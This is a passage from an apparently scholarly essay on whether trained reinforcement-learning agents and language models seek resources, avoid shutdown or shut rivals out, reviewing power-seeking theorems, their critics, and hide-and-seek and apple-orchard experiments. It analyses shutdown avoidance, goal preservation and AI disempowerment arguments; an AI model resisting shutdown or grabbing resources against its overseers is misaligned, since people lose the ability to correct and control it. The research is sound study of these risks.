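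From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. The first claim is plausible, since researchers value algorithms that can learn many different tasks. The second needs much more evidence than Montezuma's Revenge can provide. The sword example rewards items directly, so it concerns whether agents explore and can't show that they acquire unrewarded things. Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where their results don't apply or aren't worrying, including procedures that aren't retargetable and agents whose aims match human interests.

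### Agents that learn a goal in training

A trained agent may also pursue something other than the reward its designers used, as the key-hoarding agent did. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the swapping argument to such agents. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training, which they represent as a reward function. This goal must fit the training data, meaning that everything the agent does in training is optimal for it. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set.

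In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could earn the reward by learning either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Training puts no limit on how a compatible goal scores situations that the agent never encountered. The swapping argument works because those scores can be rearranged without changing anything the agent did in training. Suppose that a trained agent is in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward $r_{\text{off}}$ only once. By carrying on, the agent could reach some state with reward $r_{\text{stay}}$ and return to it repeatedly. Let $V$ be the number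 of visits to that state, with later visits discounted.

1. Shutting down is optimal only if $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $r_{\text{stay}}V$.
2. If $V$ is greater than 1, this means that $r_{\text{off}}$ is greater than $r_{\text{stay}}$.
3. After a swap of the two rewards, carrying on brings at least $r_{\text{off}}V$ and shutting down brings only $r_{\text{stay}}$, so the agent carries on.

If the agent can revisit $n$ states in this way, each goal that favours shutdown yields $n$ goals that don't. Ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is 3/4 with three such states, as with the two doors, and 99 percent with 99.

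The requirement that $V$ be greater than 1 is easy to meet. For a state where the agent can stay put after arriving on step $k$, $V$ equals $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Every such state within 22 steps therefore counts towards $n$ when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and every such state within 459 steps counts when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Agents that discount future reward less have more states that count.

The other assumptions are harder to accept. Krakovna and Kramar list them and call for work on how likely they are to hold. The agent has to learn a goal, and Turner's account of reward leaves open whether it does. The new situation has to be so different from training that the agent can't get back to any state it has seen before. And every goal in the compatible set has to be equally likely to result from training.

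CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that training assigns random values to unfamiliar situations. If it did, the agents would have had no particular reason to head for the end of the new levels. They went there because that had worked in training. An agent that carries over its old habits so closely might also carry over a habit of shutting down when told to, or of collecting keys, depending on the tasks it was trained on.

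## The view that learned acquisition depends on the task

The task-dependent view is that whether an agent learns to acquire resources depends on its reward, environment and training together. Its proponents reject both the claim that acquisitive behaviour never appears without biological origins and the claim that capable agents usually show it.

Whether the agent in the corridor learns to fetch the key can depend on the discount factor and on how much it explores. Suppose the starting cell also has a side exit that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Fetching the key and leaving by the main exit is worth $0.9^6$, or 0.53, so the best policy fetches the key. If the designer lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, the key route is worth only 0.26 and the best policy takes the side exit. Even at 0.9, an agent that finds the side exit early and explores little afterwards may never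 learn that fetching the key is better.

Most of the arguments against a general tendency come from the philosophers David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow. They are criticizing the argument that superintelligent AI will probably disempower humanity, not trying to explain what trained agents do in games. Some of their objections therefore have much less force against the modest claim that trained agents often gather resources.

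### Useful things that agents don't pursue

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that having certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents can have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

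This objection hardly applies to simple reinforcement learning agents. The hiders in hide-and-seek were not rewarded for being fair to the seekers, so their reward gave them no reason to leave the ramps alone.

Gallow's objection that acquiring resources has downsides does apply to these agents. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay the delivery.

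If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, defends the thesis with a comparison to driving. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them sometimes have to stop for fuel. The comparison works well for long journeys, but a driver on a short trip with half a tank doesn't need to stop. Whether stopping is worthwhile therefore depends on the length of the journey and how much fuel is left.

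Some defenders reply that acquiring resources will have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because an agent that could fetch the key in one step instead of three would lose less reward to discounting, wherever in the corridor the final reward was. Greater ability can reduce the reward lost to a detour for many goals at once, but it doesn't make the detour useful.

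*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more probable, the first key in the corridor promotes reaching the exit, but a second key doesn't. An argument for acquiring some of a resource is therefore not enough to justify acquiring as much of it as possible.

### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

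Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument for their conjecture about accumulating resources. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he calls the general problem "premise shifting", because the theorems establish something other than what the argument about catastrophe needs.

Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that taking resources keeps an agent's options open, since resources make more things possible and other agents could use them to interfere. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering humans can also close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The second is that agents will seek power because power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is being well placed to achieve one's goals. But an agent that wants to save the whales can also seek power in that sense, so we can't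 infer what an agent will take from others without knowing its goals.

The first route works in some environments. The key in the corridor is a resource, and holding it opens two more cells. But whether a resource opens more options than the agent loses by collecting it depends on the environment, so a general conclusion about resources would require some way of counting environments. Gallow runs into this difficulty because he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over the decisions an agent might face, though he has one for its possible desires. I think this is the most serious obstacle to the claim that capable agents usually acquire resources, because "usually" has no clear meaning without a set of tasks to count.

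### What the counting arguments count

Thorstad also criticises the theorems' method of counting reward functions. Suppose a very patient agent can enter one of three rooms or a shutdown state, and can't leave whichever it picks. If the rewards are independent random draws, shutdown is best with probability 1/4. Now suppose the designer replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, Thorstad's name for nine connected rooms that are sealed off from everything else and in which the agent can only count sheep. One of those nine is best with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Under most reward functions, the agent now does best by entering Dreamland, where it is harmless, although the designer has changed nothing about the agent.

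Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then the danger would be easy to fix. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, and so would value all nine rooms about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, and it seems right. But it means giving up the assumption that every rearrangement of the rewards deserves equal weight, and the theorem's majority depends on that assumption. Defenders would then have to argue that realistic goals distinguish among outcomes in the outside world more than among outcomes in Dreamland. That is plausible for many goals, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

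Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show how that agent will behave. He gives a value of 1 to the outcome where he helps an old lady across the street and −100 to the outcome where he robs her. If he adds blackmail and murder as possible outcomes, far more rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Under the assumption, the probability that a trained agent walks away is at most one half, and it falls with each other thing the agent could do to the snake. Thorstad thinks this badly misdescribes current systems because they learn general features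 such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

One objection is that agents sometimes learn the wrong features, as the key-hoarding agent did. Thorstad answers that such examples depend on very simple systems, and that misgeneralisation becomes rarer as agents train in a wider range of environments. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered no. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do after training in the maze. Thorstad also exaggerates when he says that the original agent ignored chests, since it did open them after taking useless detours for keys. The shield experiment by Shah and colleagues is better evidence for his point about a wider range of training, because longer training episodes prevented the agent from collecting shields it didn't need.

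But an agent may also generalise acquisition to tasks where it isn't useful. If money helps in nearly all of the hundreds of tasks an agent trains on, the agent may learn to gather money in the next task whether or not it helps there. Someone who holds the task-dependent view can accept this, because the behaviour still comes from the training tasks. In practice, though, the agent would behave much like the one the convergence view predicts.

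Turner's own argument that reward is not the optimisation target makes it harder to apply his theorem to trained networks. If networks don't learn to pursue the reward functions used to train them, a count of reward functions doesn't show how many trained networks would seek power. Thorstad similarly distinguishes external optimisation, which concerns what training rewards, from internal optimisation, which concerns what the agent learns to optimise when it produces its responses. A network may fail to seek what its reward favours, as DQN does in Montezuma's Revenge, or seek what its reward doesn't favour, as the key-hoarding agent did.

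### Choices under random desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent has randomly selected desires. He assumes that every outcome is expected to satisfy the agent equally well, that each outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that learning how much the agent likes one outcome gives no information about the rest. On these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two, such as taking a resource or leaving it.

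With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of outcome $W$ if the agent performs act $A$. If the desires are drawn from a normal distribution, the probability that $A$ is the best act increases with

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for an even spread over four. If an agent has to choose among these three acts, and no two of them share a possible outcome, their probabilities of being best are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. So there is a small bias towards leaving less to chance. Gallow also proves that with $n$ acts available, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts.

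For decisions made in several stages, he finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later and another towards preserving one's current desires. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Survival might even go against the bias towards leaving less to chance, because a novel and disruptive agent could leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life.

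A bias in Gallow's sense only makes an act more likely than it would be if all the available acts were equally likely. With a hundred acts available, an act chosen 2 percent of the time would qualify. But his results support convergence more than the list suggests. Money is useful mainly because it allows more choices later, so in many decisions the bias towards later choices will favour getting some. Gallow accepts that getting money and keeping more choices can overlap in particular decisions, but how often they do again depends on which decisions the agent faces.

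### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute a different part of the thesis, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. In one of their examples, simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. She stops painting on the second day, when she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

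A critic in a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be. Another participant distinguished two kinds of agent. The first scores every future state by the goal it has now, $\sum_t V_0(s_t)$, so it has reason to protect that goal. The second scores each state by the goal it will have when it reaches that state, $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$, so it would do best to switch immediately to a very easy goal.

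Southan answered that the paper doesn't predict what agents will do. He grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up. Given this, the argument has little bearing on trained agents. Their discounted return comes from one fixed reward function, so training would favour pressing the button if losing the goal meant losing later reward. The timing problem also concerns goals, and doesn't change the case for acquiring resources.

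### Where the three views disagree

An agent that learns to pick up a key is a counterexample to the strong version of the evolutionary view, so the comparison below uses the weak version.

| | Evolutionary view (weak version) | Instrumental convergence view | Task-dependent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that nobody selected with resources in mind | Agents acquire only what each task calls for | Most capable agents acquire resources | The share depends on the tasks |
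| Increasing capability | No growing appetite for resources | More acquisition in most tasks | More where it pays, less where it wastes reward |
| A resource that has stopped being useful | Agents stop collecting it, at once or after some experience | Agents stop once they can tell it is useless | Agents may continue if training never included useless resources |
| A chance to put off the end of an episode | Agents take it only if the task calls for it | Agents take it under most rewards | Agents take it if further steps earn reward, and hurry to the end if they cost reward |
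| Rivals for the same resource | No urge to dominate them | Capable agents tend to shut them out | Agents shut them out if this earns more than it costs |

The evolutionary and task-dependent views differ most over resources that have become useless. If an agent keeps collecting them after plenty of experience, training has produced a drive that nobody built in, which is possible under the task-dependent view but not the evolutionary one. The convergence and task-dependent views both predict that hiders will lock ramps, so telling them apart requires finding out how common such behaviour is across many tasks.

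A defender of the task-dependent view could explain any result by looking afterwards for a way that acquisition increased the agent's return. Before running the agent, researchers therefore have to work out from the reward, the environment and the training whether acquisition would increase its return. In the corridor with the side exit, they would predict that a well-trained agent fetches the key with a discount factor of 0.9 and ignores it with a factor of 0.8.

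## Agents that shut rivals out in hide-and-seek and apple-gathering games

The hide-and-seek agents got no reward for controlling objects or each other. Baker and colleagues built the game in a physics simulator, with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change from episode to episode. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. On each step after that, the hiders get +1 if they are all hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get −10 for straying outside the play area, an 18-metre square.

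Agents can move, drag the nearest object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so a hider that locks a ramp keeps the seekers from moving it for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the hiders shut themselves in a shelter, and the seekers take 44 steps to fetch a ramp and climb in. The hiders earn 44 points while hidden and lose 100 afterwards, for a total of −56. If they first lock the ramps far from the shelter and the shelter holds, they earn 144, which is 200 points more. The reward comes late, but the discount factor is 0.998, so a point that arrives 96 steps later keeps about 83 percent of its value.

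### Six stages of strategy

The agents learned by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. One network controlled both teams, and its observations included which team the agent was on. Baker and colleagues did not need population-based training, in which researchers train many agents in parallel and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones. The agents went through six stages.

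| Stage | What the agents learned | Episodes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
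| Box surfing | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before they build | After box surfing |

The counts are approximate. In a separate analysis of training scale, Baker and colleagues report that their default model took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence.

Box surfing exploits a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent move itself without touching the ground. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it and rides it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. OpenAI, the AI company where nearly all of them worked, wrote in a post on the experiment that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

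To stop the surfing, the hiders have to lock every box they are not using, which takes a lot of work. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Single hiders and teams of two often ran out of time, which probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they found the defence.

The order in which the hiders' strategies emerged suggests that they learned to lock things in response to particular threats. They were locking boxes from about 25 million episodes onwards and could have locked the ramps too, but locking ramps away became a strategy only after the seekers had begun to climb them, some 75 million episodes later. The seekers learned to surf after another 270 million episodes, and the hiders learned to lock all the boxes only after that. The reward was the same throughout, and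 hiders with a general appetite for control would have had no reason to wait.

The delay also shows how little foresight the agents had. The hiders learned to lock the ramps only after losing many games. An agent that reasoned from the rules, as Omohundro and Bostrom imagine, could have seen that ramps would let seekers into shelters and locked them before any seeker used one.

The network also drags ramps away from the shelter when it plays a hider and towards the shelter when it plays a seeker.

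The hiders can keep a ramp from the seekers without locking it. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler environment with two boxes, a ramp, and a single corner room with one or two doorways, where agents can lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders pull the ramp into the room and then block the doorways with the boxes. In one episode, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

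### Settings in which ramp defence never appears

Baker and colleagues varied how much of the environment changed between episodes and counted the stages the agents reached. The reward was the same in every setting.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
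| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Ramp defence is the fourth stage, so the hiders in the last three settings never learned it. In two of those settings, they ran away and carried boxes as shields.

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies to emerge. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the effect comes from the walls. With random walls, one hider and one seeker still went through all six stages, even with seven boxes of fixed shape. Removing the walls while leaving everything else random cut the number of stages to four. But removing the walls also left hiders with nothing to build against or hide behind, so the experiment cannot show whether the drop came from less variety or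 from the absence of walls itself.

Whether the agents learned ramp defence also depended on the training procedure. The default model learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play. OpenAI reports that agents trained on batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached ramp defence in the allotted episodes. The network that estimates future reward during training normally receives information about the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent itself could see, the agents learned to use ramps but not to defend against them, with the same amount of computing.

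These results fit the task-dependent view well. No one could have predicted from the reward alone whether the hiders would lock ramps, because that also depended on the walls, the size of the teams and the size of the training batch. The results do not refute the convergence view, since its defenders can say that the weaker training runs produced agents that were not capable enough. But the agents in the arena without walls trained with the same batch size as the others, so defenders would have to explain those agents' behaviour by the environment, as the task-dependent view does.

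It is harder to tell whether the locking ever becomes a learned drive. A direct test would be to pair trained hiders with seekers that never use ramps and see whether the hiders still lock ramps away. The nearest evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, who retrained hide-and-seek agents on new tasks, including building a shelter around a cylinder. On that task, the agents ended with the same reward as agents that started from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly. A strong general tendency to build shelters should have given them a head start, but the researchers had reset the last layer of the network before retraining, which may have erased such a tendency.

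When an arena had three or four ramps instead of the two used in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually. This suggests they had learned something more general than how to deal with exactly two ramps, though Baker and colleagues measured reward in this test, not the number of locked ramps.

### Hiders that walled in the seekers

Baker and colleagues also added food to the game. In the simplest variant, five food pellets lay near the centre, and hiders could eat them only after the preparation phase and only while every hider was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food, and how much they ate closely followed how well they could defend it. Consumption fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. In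 this variant, the hiders acquired territory because it contained food, which they were directly rewarded for eating.

In another variant, a single food pellet disappeared when a hider came close, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To be sure of the next pellet, the hiders needed a fort that covered the whole square.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the arena's area | What the hiders learned |
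|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8 percent | A fort around the whole square, after 15 billion samples of experience |
| 1/5 | 4 percent | A fort around the whole square, after 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.3 percent | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food |

With the largest square, the hiders ignored the food even though they were directly rewarded for it. Perhaps building a bigger fort took more time than the food was worth, or perhaps it was worthwhile but the agents never discovered it. Baker and colleagues don't say which. Either way, rewarding the agents for a resource was not enough to make them acquire it.

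The most striking result came from a variant called the food protection game, which has no reward for hiding. Three hiders and two seekers play in an arena with seven elongated boxes. Fifty pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two thirds as long as the arena's. Each pellet that a seeker collects gives every seeker +3 and then disappears for good, and the hiders' reward is the negative of the seekers'. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the first 100, and they have to stand still for the last 60.

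In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third quickly brought a box without blocking the other two hiders' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible, and write that the hiders' behavior was "completely surprising" to them.

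In hindsight, this makes sense because a square with sides two thirds as long as the arena's covers four ninths of the floor, and seven boxes can enclose only a small part of that. Two seekers in a corner take up little room, and the arena's walls already close off two sides.

The hiders also learned the strategy under different rules. In the standard version, they lost a point for standing too close to a wall after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, they learned the strategy with half as much training, and one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, including during the pushing, learning took twice as long as in the standard version. The hiders then stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

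This is plainly exclusion, because it takes away other agents' ability to act. But it is weaker than it looks as a counterexample to the claim that exclusion needs a built-in drive. The hiders lose points only when seekers eat, so the reward directly opposes the seekers getting any food. The designers neither rewarded nor foresaw the method. The ramps in ordinary hide-and-seek are a cleaner case for objects, since the visibility reward includes no term for them. The food protection game better shows that designers can know the reward exactly, think about what it will produce, and still fail to predict whom or what the agents will confine.

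### Tagging a rival to get its apples

The hide-and-seek teams have directly opposed rewards, but *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which two agents can both do well. In Gathering, the agents move around a grid and get +1 for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a set delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. The researchers call this tagging, and it brings neither agent any reward or penalty.

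The two agents learned separately, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural-network version of the Q-learning algorithm that the corridor agent used. Neither modelled the other as a learner, so each treated its rival as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training, Leibo and colleagues measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a tag removed the rival for longer.

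A rough calculation shows why both settings should matter. Let $q$ be the number of apples that grow per step and $m$ the most that one agent can collect per step. Two peaceful agents get $\min(m, q/2)$ each per step, and an agent on its own gets $\min(m, q)$. If tagging costs an agent $c$ steps of collecting and removes its rival for $N$ steps, tagging pays when

$$N\left[\min(m,q)-\min\left(m,\tfrac{q}{2}\right)\right] > c\,\min\left(m,\tfrac{q}{2}\right)$$

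When apples are scarce ($q$ is at most $m$), this reduces to $N > c$. When $q$ is $1.5m$, the rival has to be away for more than $3c$ steps. Once $q$ reaches $2m$, the left-hand side is zero and tagging never helps, because each agent is already collecting apples as fast as it can. The calculation leaves out the risk that the rival shoots back, and it assumes the agent collects no apples while it aims. But it uses only the rules of the game, so researchers could do it before training any agents, which a fair test of the task-dependent view requires.

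Leibo and colleagues also found that when apples were extremely abundant, even agents with a high discount rate did not learn to tag. When apples were less abundant, agents with a higher discount rate tagged more readily than those with a lower one. Tagging brings no immediate reward, and the agent gets extra apples only once its rival is gone.

The experiment gives better evidence about exclusion than about acquisition, because it rewards agents for collecting apples but not for removing each other. The reward for apples is a built-in drive, and in Gathering it was enough to make agents drive each other off, although LeCun expects machines to seek domination only if people hardwire that desire into them. LeCun can still reply that the agents did not desire domination for its own sake, which is the weak version of the evolutionary view. Agents did not learn to tag when apples were very abundant,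 which supports that reply.

To find out what incentives the agents faced, Leibo and colleagues took aggressive agents that had trained under scarcity and peaceful ones that had trained under abundance, matched them against each other and recorded how many apples each collected. Let $R$ be the payoff to each of two peaceful agents, $P$ the payoff to each of two aggressive ones, $T$ the payoff to an aggressive agent that meets a peaceful one, and $S$ the payoff to its victim. In most of the settings where the agents' individual and common interests conflicted, the order was

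$$T > R > P > S$$

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents do better if neither tags than if both do, but each is better off tagging whatever its rival does. Since $T$ is greater than $R$, an agent can gain by removing a peaceful rival and taking all the apples. Since $P$ is greater than $S$, it also does better to tag back when its rival is aggressive. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent can therefore have a reason to tag even if it would otherwise have shared the apples.

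The published results of these matches are payoffs, which do not show whether the aggressive agents fired less when apples were plentiful. That comparison would help distinguish a learned strategy from a learned drive. Different agents trained in each setting, so the differences between settings show that abundance prevents tagging from developing, but not that it would stop an agent that has already learned to tag.

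### More capable agents in two games

Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, and agents with larger networks tagged their rivals more often in Gathering. They argue that an agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving opponent takes skill, which a larger network can learn.

In Wolfpack, another game in the same paper, a larger network had the opposite effect. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. Hunting alone is easier to learn than hunting together, which takes coordination. Agents with larger networks hunted alone less often.

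The larger networks were better at whichever behaviour was harder to learn, which was aggression in one game and cooperation in the other. This is evidence against the idea that greater ability generally makes agents shut rivals out, since the larger networks would then have been less cooperative in both games. It fits the task-dependent prediction that more capable agents will acquire and exclude more where doing so earns more reward. However, these networks were very small, with two layers of 32 units by default, and two games are too few to establish a trend.

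In Gathering, each agent learned from a store of its recent experience, and agents with a larger store became less aggressive on the whole, tagging less often. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim.

### Territory in a shared orchard

The apples in Gathering always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts the same kind of learning agents in an orchard that they can destroy. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. It is 10 percent per step with more than four nearby, 5 percent with three or four, and 1 percent with one or two. With none it is zero, so that part of the orchard stays bare until the episode ends.

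Each agent gets a reward for the apples it collects. It can also fire a beam that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, nobody gets a reward or a penalty for a hit, but an agent that takes time to aim collects fewer apples.

An agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest without exhausting it. Groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents quickly learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover. The agents had learned that when apples were very scarce, they could use the beam to remove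 a competitor and take the apples it would have eaten.

The same agents thus stopped using the beam while it was useless and resumed when scarcity made it useful, without any change in the reward function. Together with the timing of the ramp defence in hide-and-seek, this is good evidence that agents in these games exclude rivals when doing so earns them more reward. It also counts against the idea that the agents were inclined towards aggression from the start.

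Over the course of training, tagging spread from times when apples were scarce to situations where they were more and more plentiful. Perolat and colleagues' estimates of the payoffs suggest that tagging still benefited the agents that did it, rather than being a habit that had spread beyond its use. After 3,000 episodes, an agent with a tagging policy got a higher return than one without, however many of the others tagged. The group's average return would have been highest if seven of the agents had used policies without tagging. These estimates compare whole policies, so they can't rule out that some individual shots were useless.

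Once agents began tagging each other out of the game, fewer were harvesting at a time, and the apples could grow back. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. In a comparison run without tagging, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would hold territory by giving the beam to only one agent out of twelve. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map. It stayed within a smaller area than they did, collected more apples, and usually kept its own patch healthy, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest. The agent received no reward for holding land, but the researchers had given it a large advantage, which they write was necessary to give an agent the chance to exclude others.

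They then returned the beam to all twelve agents and changed the map so that walls divided the orchard into regions. The agents' returns became much more unequal when each region had a single entrance. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the map where the regions were equally rich, but they never did when one region was richer than the rest. Learning first brought no such advantage when there were extra entrances or no walls.

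Walls therefore mattered in both the orchard and hide-and-seek. The effect is easier to interpret in the orchard, because the maps with one entrance, several entrances and no walls had the same arrangement of apples. The agents and their rewards were the same too, so the difference in inequality must come from how easily agents could keep others out.

### Language models in the apple games

More recently, Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, asked language models to write programs that play Gathering. Ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised over three rounds with the aim of raising the average reward per agent. In one condition, the model received only that average after each round. In the other, it also received scores for how fairly the agents shared the apples, how long the apples lasted and how peacefully the agents behaved.

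One program from the reward-only condition gives each agent a vertical strip of the map and includes rules for combat. An agent fires whenever it can finish off a rival, chases opponents that have taken one hit, and shoots first at anyone within two squares. A program from the other condition gives each agent the squares it can reach before anyone else, and no agent ever fires. The agents collected almost the same number of apples in both conditions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they collected a combined 4.58 apples per step in the reward-only condition and 4.59 in the other. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.47 and 3.53.

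The combat rules are odd, because all ten agents run the same program. When one agent removes another, the winner gains only apples that the loser would have collected, and both waste time. The average reward therefore gives the model no reason to write such rules. They may come from the prompt, which described the beam as a way to remove rivals and supplied functions for aiming it, or from the human writing that language models learn from, which is full of conflict over resources. A proponent of the evolutionary view could argue that the models picked up an evolved human habit second-hand. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained had no human examples to copy, so they are better evidence on whether exclusion needs biological origins.

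In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models play an orchard game directly. Five agents share an orchard where an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent can zap another agent, sending it back to a starting point and freezing it for 12 steps. Nobody gains or loses points from a zap. Each model is told that only its own points count. The agents play five trials on the same map and can carry notes from one trial to the next.

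Eight models played in teams of five copies, and every team ran out of apples before the end of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going much longer than the other models because its agents worked out that they should wait for apples to grow back. They held back most in the second trial and less after that. From the third trial on, the agents concluded in almost all of their notes that holding back was not worthwhile, because the other agents would strip the trees anyway.

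Guo and colleagues then put five different models in the same orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 soon stopped leaving apples to grow back, writing in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The mixed team exhausted the orchard as quickly as the less restrained models had done on their own. The notes may not reveal what caused the behaviour, but the comparison between teams shows, without relying on them, that the same model with the same instructions took more or less depending on which models it shared the orchard with.

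The orchard's lifetime and the agents' returns don't show how often any agent fired, so these results are evidence of harvesting too fast, not of shutting rivals out. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, the language models did not train on the game. They had five trials, while Perolat and colleagues' agents needed about 1,500 episodes before tagging began to restore their orchard.

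## Resource and territory control in strategy games

The agents in Gathering and the orchard earned a point for every apple, so they were rewarded directly for collecting the resource they fought over. Strategy games allow a stricter test because a designer can reward an agent only for winning, so that gold, pieces and land matter only as means to that end. Agents do gather these things, but so does any competent player, so the gathering alone proves little. The more important questions are what else the agents were rewarded for and what they already knew when reinforcement learning began.

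| System | Game | What earned reward | What training started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Winning, plus gold, experience, enemy buildings and more | Self-play, with hand-written rules for buying items |
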